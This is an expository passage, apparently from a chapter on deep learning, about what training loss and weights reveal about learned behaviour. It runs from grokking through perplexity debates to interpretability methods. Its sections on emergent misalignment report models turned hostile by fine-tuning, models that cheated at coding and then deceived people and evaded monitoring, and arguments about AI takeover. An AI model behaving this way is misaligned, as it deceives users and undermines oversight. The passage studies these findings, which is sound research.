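Testing a causal claim requires changing the weights. Chen and colleagues took a step towards this by using their Reader to choose which weights of the original Qwen3-14B to edit. They selected 0.5% of the rows in the model's weight matrices using the gradient of the Reader's loss on a sentence claiming that the model had learned to refuse dangerous requests. Setting these rows to zero raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 57.9% to 64.1%. Zeroing rows selected with the opposite sentence lowered it to 55.4%. Gradients from the original model did not produce these opposite effects, so training the Reader had linked descriptions to weights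 in a way that could guide edits. But these edits removed weights from the original model rather than changes made by fine-tuning. To confirm the description of a particular fine-tuning difference, an experimenter would have to undo the part thought to be responsible, then check that the described behaviour disappeared and the others remained. Even then, the behaviour could survive because another part of the difference is enough to produce it, as the CLIP results show.

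## Does a small gap show what the network has learned?

A low training loss is not enough to establish what a network has learned, which is one reason to interpret its weights. The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs. It does not directly restrict what the network outputs for other inputs, or how it computes any of its outputs.

Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 2, 4 and 6. Both of these functions fit perfectly:

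f(x) = 2x

g(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

For an input of 4, f gives 8 and g gives 14, so a single held-out example can distinguish them. But a network that doubles its input and one that adds the input to itself always give the same output, so no example can tell them apart. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where several explanations fit the evidence equally well.

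Many solutions can fit the training data, but the starting weights, the network's design and the optimizer make training more likely to reach some than others. We therefore need experiments to find out how much it matters that other solutions would also fit.

### Fitting random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. They gave each training photograph in CIFAR-10 one of the ten labels at random, then trained a network with about 1.6 million weights. It learned to give every training image its assigned label, but got only about 10% of the test images right, as expected from guessing. When they trained the same network on the real labels, it also got every training image right, but got about 86% of the test images right.

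Training accuracy was the same in both cases, so it gave no evidence that the network had learned to recognise anything. The experiment shows that networks can memorise, but not that memorising is all they do when there is a real pattern to find.

The course of training can show more about what a network has learned than the final training loss does. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured how often a model got a training problem right before it began to copy the exact steps of the given solution. This early accuracy predicted accuracy on new problems with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A model that can solve a problem before memorising its solution has probably learned something it can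 use on other problems. Choosing additional training data to resemble the problems with low early accuracy made the data 1.5 to 2 times as efficient.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later. Alethea Power and co-workers reported this in 2022 and named it grokking. They trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders. In one run, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 updates, but accuracy on held-out examples took nearly a million updates to reach the same level.

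A standard task is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number n. On a clock, n = 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. The experiments in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) use n = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and train on 30% of them. A network can memorise the answers to those pairs, about 3,800 in all, but it needs a rule to get the remaining pairs right.

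In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happened inside such a network. It memorised the training pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built a general method for adding, but held-out performance stayed poor because the memorised answers interfered with the output. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights than the general method, and the held-out loss dropped sharply. The training loss was already low before the general method took over, so it barely reflected the change.

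### The algorithm inside

The general method uses trigonometry. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, summarise the account that Nanda's group gave:

1. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/n. The frequency k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
2. It adds the angles of the two numbers.
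3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is correct.

For 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the angles are 240° and 180°. They add to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, and the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.87. With n = 113, a neighbour would score 0.998, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer.

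Using several circles solves this problem. For a twelve-hour clock, a second circle with k = 5 places neighbouring numbers 150° apart. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1. The networks that Nanda's group studied used three to eight frequencies. Many other studies have found circles too. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the circle usually becomes visible in the weights of the last layer before it has fully formed in the representations of the input numbers.

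### The clock and the pizza

Adding two angles α and β requires multiplication, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second method that avoids it. The paper calls the method above the clock and the new one the pizza. The pizza averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 2 o'clock. For 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 2 o'clock again. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre.

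The pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 lie on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the sums differ. The score for an answer c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The first factor makes the network less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The clock's score lacks this factor, so Zhong and colleagues could use it to tell the methods apart. They trained two types of network with n = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed, uniform attention. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

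That network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% when they kept three. Different circles place different pairs opposite each other, so one can correct another's errors. The network with ordinary attention kept 100% accuracy with three circles. Small changes in design had apparently led to different algorithms for the same task. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by checking the outputs for all possible inputs, which did not show how the layer doubles it.

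Later work disputes that the algorithms are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and grouped the hidden units by frequency to examine each group as a whole. In both the clock and the pizza network, the first layer's activity formed the same filled disc, the shape expected from adding the two points, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. They conclude that the clock as originally described is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They found another shape, a torus, in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of combined, but the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

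McCracken and colleagues also argue for a single algorithm, but at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every group. The groups are only approximate, so the method works even when n is prime. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of n. Clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all followed this pattern.

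Whether this counts as one algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs. The clock network scored 0.85 and the pizza network 0.17. McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm allows for such differences. The evidence for a shared first stage is strong, and it suggests that training on this task leads to a narrower range of mechanisms than the logical point alone would allow. But researchers established this by examining the networks' internal activity, since networks that answer every question correctly can't be told apart by their accuracy.

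### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a good score on held-out data only measures performance on inputs similar to the training data. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and co-workers trained many copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more when the researchers pixelated the images or changed their contrast. The researchers could not tell from the usual test which copy would be reliable under new conditions, because nothing in the training or the test had favoured one over another. They called this problem underspecification and found similar problems in medical imaging and language processing.

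The optimizer can affect which solution a network reaches. For example, suppose the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with both weights at 0 and trains on one input, (2, 1), with a target of 5. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the inputs and stops at (2, 1). A method that moves both weights equally far, as Adam's first step does, stops at about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions have zero loss, but for the input (1, −1), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

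Bhavya Vasudeva and co-workers reported in 2025 that small networks trained with gradient descent tended to separate two classes with a simpler boundary than networks trained with Adam. In the same year, Razvan Pascanu and co-workers argued that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for their speed. Hong Liu and co-workers found in 2022 that language models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks. The optimizer's effect is harder to isolate in large models because a better optimizer usually also reaches a lower loss, which might account for any improvement.

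### Predicting orbits without Newton

A planet's next position can be predicted by calculating the force on it, as Newton did, or by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing along the curve. Good predictions alone therefore do not show that a network has learned about forces.

Keyon Vafa and co-workers tested this in 2025. They trained a network similar to a language model on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions very accurately, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to output the force on the planet. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, it should have adapted easily, but it predicted forces poorly. Symbolic regression, which they used to search for a simple formula that fit these force predictions, produced formulas that looked nothing like Newton's law. They concluded that the network relied on shortcuts that worked for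 predicting orbits but did not carry over to related tasks.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reply that the fine-tuning damaged what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment with a network of 109 million weights, but left those weights unchanged and trained a linear probe, a single weighted sum that estimates the force from the network's internal activity. The table shows the results on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the original training range.

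| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The raw inputs gave a much weaker result, so the network must have computed much of what made the force available. Internò and colleagues trace the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always the same, whereas it had varied in the original training. The units that changed most during fine-tuning carried less information afterwards about speed and distance from the star, but information about mass survived. Because the force depends on distance, the network had lost some of the information needed to calculate it.

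Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks had learned to predict the next state well, and linear probes could barely recover the gas's energy. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network learned the energy during the test.

The reply weakens Vafa's evidence that the network had learned nothing about force, but it doesn't show that the network used force to predict orbits. Information can be present in a network's activity without affecting its output. An experimenter could test whether the network uses this information by altering the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly. The formula recovered from the probe contained an inverse-square term, as Newton's law does, but it also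 contained terms that are not in Newton's law. The two groups also asked somewhat different questions. Vafa's group tested what the network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples, and a poor result there matters in practice even if the information was already present.

Changing the training setup can change what a network learns. Internò and colleagues cite 2026 work by Liu and co-workers, who had the network predict continuous positions, added noise to its inputs, and limited how far back it could look. With these changes, their networks learned Newtonian physics almost perfectly. Limiting how far back a network can look makes it harder to fit a whole ellipse, so the force becomes more useful for prediction.

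### Identical pictures, different insides

Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues suggested in 2025 that ordinary training often produces disorganised internal representations, even when the output is perfect. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured when separate parts of the network handle pieces of what should be one concept, and entangled when a single part affects several concepts that should be independent.

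Their main evidence comes from networks that take a position in an image and output its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the picture they liked best from a set of random variations. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures, and the outputs were essentially identical. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth while leaving the rest intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

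This is a vivid example of how little the loss reveals, but there are reasons to doubt that it applies widely. Each network learned only one picture. The target did not reward a movable mouth, whereas people choosing among Picbreeder's variations may have favoured networks whose changes made visual sense. A large network trained on millions of varied images is more likely to represent a mouth as one thing, because mouths appear in many positions. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and co-workers argued, more optimistically, that different networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. The shared circles in modular addition also suggest that gradient descent can find orderly solutions when the task has a clear structure. Kumar and Stanley's hypothesis remains plausible for large models, but the pictures do not establish it.

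### Narrow targets with broad effects

Fine-tuning can teach a network things even further removed from what its targets show. One example is the student model that picked up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a more alarming example, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions, while the original model never did.

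A control model trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a computer security class, did not become hostile. The target code was the same in both cases, so the code alone could not have caused the change. The difference was that in the first case the code made sense as the work of someone willing to harm the user, while in the second it was what the user had asked for.

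One explanation is that the model learned to imitate a type of character. Pretraining had taught it to continue text by many kinds of author, including malicious ones. Making a malicious author more probable raises the probability of all 6,000 insecure answers at once, so gradient descent tends to push the model in that direction. Miles Wang and co-workers at OpenAI found evidence for this later in 2025. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with particular kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" that strongly affected the hostile answers. Strengthening this pattern made a model more hostile, and suppressing it reduced the hostility. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

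Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-workers asked why the model doesn't learn only the narrow behaviour. They produced the same effect with bad medical advice, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. They could also train a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution, in which the model misbehaves on other subjects too, reached a low loss with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable when they added noise. Both solutions fit the targets, but ordinary training favoured the one the researchers had not intended.

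Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. 极客慢生活 (2026) reports in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese column on AI training, that Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that a model trained on programming tasks, after learning to cheat on them, also deceived people and evaded monitoring in situations it had not been trained on. They also found that these wider effects largely disappeared when the training instructions permitted the cheating. This matches Betley's control, in which the same output had a different effect because the request gave it a different meaning.

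### Perplexity as a measure of ability

Despite these examples, a lower loss on large and varied collections of text has gone along with greater ability for years, and AI companies use the loss to plan their training. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using it, in the form of perplexity, as a public yardstick.

Perplexity, as before, is e raised to the average loss. If a model gives the N tokens of a text probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, this works out as

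(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is the cube root of 100, or about 4.64. Perplexity and loss always rank models in the same order on the same tokens. Pachocki argues for using perplexity to compare AI developers and to inform shared safety standards.

Predicting text well should require ability, because a text may contain a worked proof, the output of a program, or the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story, and a model predicts these better if it can work them out. But such tokens are rare, so a large improvement on them barely changes the average loss. If one token in 1,000 is the result of a difficult calculation, and the model raises the probability it assigns to that token from 0.01 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only 0.0045.

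overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

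### What the yardstick misses

Kaplan agrees that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared losses with its own index of overall capability. 极客慢生活 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
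| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scored below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

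OpenAI's own data show the same pattern over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, must therefore have come from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

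The best estimate of how much each part contributes comes from models with public weights. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained version. Together these explained 90% of the variation. But among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the overall rate of improvement for the best open models. That percentage is quite uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75%, and Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

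Perplexity and later training are therefore both important, and they don't conflict. Reinforcement learning trains the model for a goal other than predicting text, so we have no reason to expect its effects in the pretraining loss. OpenAI has also said, according to overfeed.news, that reasoning in words before answering does not lower perplexity, although it can greatly improve answers to hard questions.

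### Comparing and manipulating perplexity

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, according to *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. Suppose two models both give the word "kettle" a probability of 0.1. One treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on the word is 10. The other splits it into "ket" and "tle", with probabilities of 0.1 and 1, so its perplexity is the square root of 10, or 3.16, although the two models predict the word equally well. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov adjusted his figures for tokenization, but Don't Worry About the Vase says OpenAI's graph might not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

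OpenAI measured its models on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models are trained with more emphasis on code, so their scores might exaggerate general progress. Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of text makes little difference. He measured perplexity on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all more recent than the models' training data, and the three sets of results agreed closely.

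A bigger problem arises if companies have a reason to keep their perplexity high. OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models become, with safeguards in place before each further step, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity would be one way to define such limits. But in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that an extremely capable model could have infinite perplexity if it never wrote the letter Z, because it would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Inspectors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training. According to Lorica, Kaplan also replied that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning,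 which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to develop better training methods.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Companies are hard to compare, some progress happens outside pretraining, nobody knows the irreducible loss, and a perplexity figure is far removed from tests of specific abilities. Researchers cannot tell from a loss of 0.76 whether a model can find flaws in software or design an experiment, so they have to test for each ability separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

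## Is a trained network better understood through its training or through its weights?

Researchers cannot tell from a low loss how a network produces its answers, so some study how the network was trained and others study its final weights.

### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue for understanding a network through its training. A program of fewer than 100 lines can train a network to recognise objects. It sets out the network's structure, the loss and the update rule, and a student can learn what each line does. But the trained network has millions of weights, and a person can inspect all of them, and all the activity inside the network, and still not know how it tells a cat from a dog.

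Lillicrap and Kording explain this difference by compressibility, meaning how far a description can shrink before performance suffers. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly. Many books give advice on the game, but the rules left out of any short list still matter a great deal.

Suppose there are a million rules, ranked by importance. If each rule is half as important as the one before, the first three account for 87.5% of the total importance. If importance instead falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first three account for 13% and the first hundred for only 36%.

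Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be more like Go, because most of what they learn comes from the world, which is full of particular facts. No one could work out from general principles that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. At the time, engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

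Lillicrap and Kording also consider the recipe more useful than the weights, because engineers can adapt it to new problems, while the weights are mostly useful for the task they were trained on. That argument has weakened since 2019, because engineers now routinely fine-tune one set of weights for many tasks and can even add or subtract the resulting changes in the weights.

A description of how a network was trained is short only if it leaves out the data. The code, the data and the random choices made during training are together enough to reproduce the weights, so the weights can't contain more information than these combined. But a language model may be trained on trillions of tokens, and nobody can hold those in mind any more than they can the weights.

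### What theories of training can predict

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that training will eventually have a theory like mechanics in physics, with equations that predict what researchers measure. Part of its evidence is that mathematicians can already solve some simple networks exactly.

The network that outputs w₁ · w₂ is a small example. Suppose both weights start at the same small value, a is their product and s is the target. With squared error and very small steps, a follows

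da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because *a* is close to zero, then speeds up, and slows again as *a* approaches the target *s*. If *a* starts at 0.01, it takes 0.75 units of time to get halfway to a target of 4, but 2.3 units to get halfway to a target of 1.

Under certain conditions on the inputs and starting weights, a deep linear network behaves like a collection of such pairs. Each pair learns one pattern linking inputs to outputs, and s is its strength. The network therefore learns strong patterns first. When the pattern of strength 4 is half learned, the pattern of strength 1 has reached only 4% of its final value. Nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first too.

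Other theories describe a network with infinitely many hidden units. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight barely changes during training, but together these small changes alter the output a great deal. Gradient similarity stays constant, so theorists can calculate what the trained network will output. However, the hidden activities also barely change, so these theories don't explain how a network develops new internal features.

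If designers shrink the output layer's weights more strongly as the network gets wider, the hidden activities do change. The theory of this case shows how to scale the learning rate with width, so that engineers can find a good rate on a small network and use it on a much larger one. Central flows, described earlier, explain how the learning rate shapes the path of training.

Developmental interpretability studies training as a series of stages, in which a network moves from one kind of solution to another. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in 2009. With n training examples, the theory scores a solution roughly by

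nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The value of λ is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Lower scores are better. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.52 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 100. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution wins by 589 to 1,191. With 100,000 examples, the complex one wins by 51,151 to 52,115. The formula describes an ideal learner that weighs up all possible settings of the weights, so researchers have to show separately that gradient descent makes similar transitions.

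These theories mostly concern overall quantities, such as the loss, the sharpness or the order in which a network learns broad patterns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes tracking individual weights in practical systems as nearly hopeless. It compares the theory of training to physics and the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and accepts that the theory of training alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

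Knowing the training rule does not tell us what one particular network will do. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short, informal reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) object that understanding a network's code is different from understanding the network. Earlier experiments support them. The same program produced a network that recognised photographs when the labels were real and one that only memorised them when the labels were random. Copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights also behaved differently on altered images.

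### The claim that AI systems are grown

In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are grown more than built. He compared training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. Amodei concluded that researchers urgently need better ways to look inside networks, and hoped that by 2027 such methods would reliably detect most problems.

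In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights but not the mind it produces, and so cannot choose what that mind will want. Training acts on behaviour, and many different drives could lead to the same behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. They expect a superhuman AI built with current methods to pursue goals nobody intended and to kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development.

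Critics mostly dispute what follows from the claim. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over an animal or a child, because developers can directly adjust every connection in the network in response to its behaviour. In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that AI developers are trying to make their systems behave well in new situations, whereas evolution involved no effort to produce creatures that would keep pursuing its "goal" in unfamiliar environments.

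Both sides accept that nobody writes the weights by hand. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes networks as trained on data instead of programmed with rules. But this doesn't establish how far a network's goals will differ from what its developers wanted. Both sides can cite emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model hostile in ways its targets never showed, and a few hundred harmless examples then restored its good behaviour. However, researchers could still check how these models behaved, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about cases where they can't.

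### Superposition

For several years, the main reason to doubt that anyone could interpret a network's weights was the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network can store more concepts than it has hidden neurons by representing each concept as a distinct pattern of activity across many of them.

Two neurons can store three concepts, A, B and C, if the concepts' activity patterns point in three evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can check for a concept by taking the dot product of that concept's pattern with the neurons' current activity.

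| Concepts present | Activity of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one concept is present, a ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves the right answer. When A and B are both present, they interfere and each reading falls by half. The arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together. Adding neurons makes room for far more patterns that barely interfere.

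If networks work this way, neither neuron has a meaning of its own, and a weight leaving either one affects several concepts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one concept, but the rewriting loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth,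 of the computation.

### The return to single neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, had helped to find the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

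Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these strings were unrelated.

He also retrained Inception v1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but 99–100% were easy to interpret in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation can be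 and still count, and on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two questions that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

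Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. If so, the extra dictionary that an autoencoder learns may often be unnecessary.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Superposition could also occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream, the list of activities that shortcuts carry from layer to layer. That list has to hold information for every later layer, so it needs compression more.

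### Splitting the weights into parts

Even a clear description of a neuron leaves open how the weights produce its activity. Parameter decomposition tries to answer this by splitting the weights themselves into parts that a network uses on different inputs. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these four weights:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| To output 2 | 1 | 3 |

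We can write this table as the sum of two simpler ones. In the first, all four weights are 2. In the second, they are 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. The first table produces the whole output for the input (1, 1), which is (4, 4), and the second produces the whole output for (1, −1), which is (2, −2). Each weight of 3 is the sum of 2 from the first table and 1 from the second, so it can't be assigned to just one of them.

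Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a language model with 67 million weights in four layers. Their method, VPD, looks for parts with four properties:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
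- Each part is as simple as possible, like the two in the example.

The third property guards against misleading explanations. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they seem irrelevant, but removing only one shifts it by 5. VPD therefore searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the parts so that even these change it little.

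Many of the resulting parts had recognisable roles. In one layer, two of them work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Parts of attention layers typically span several attention heads, which may be why researchers who studied one head at a time often found no clear role. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to edit the weights by hand, and this changed how the model predicts words about emotions in the way they expected. That result is stronger evidence than a plausible label. But their model is tiny by current standards, and they describe the edit as a proof of concept.

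### Networks with most weights set to zero

Researchers can train a network to be easier to understand than an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

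*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that in transformers where most weights are zero, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Weights are therefore hard to interpret partly because of how we train networks.

The drawback of a sparse model is that it needs far more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same ability, and OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping larger models readable. They also trained "bridges", which translate between the activity of a sparse model and an existing ordinary model. These could eventually help to explain models that people use, but a clear circuit in the sparse model is only indirect evidence about the ordinary one.

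### Reading weights as words

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, read the weights of ordinary models by working out which tokens they make more or less probable. They treat the weights in columns, where a column w holds all the weights through which one activity feeds into a layer's output. If that activity rises by a small amount ε, the logits change by about

ε · U · J · w

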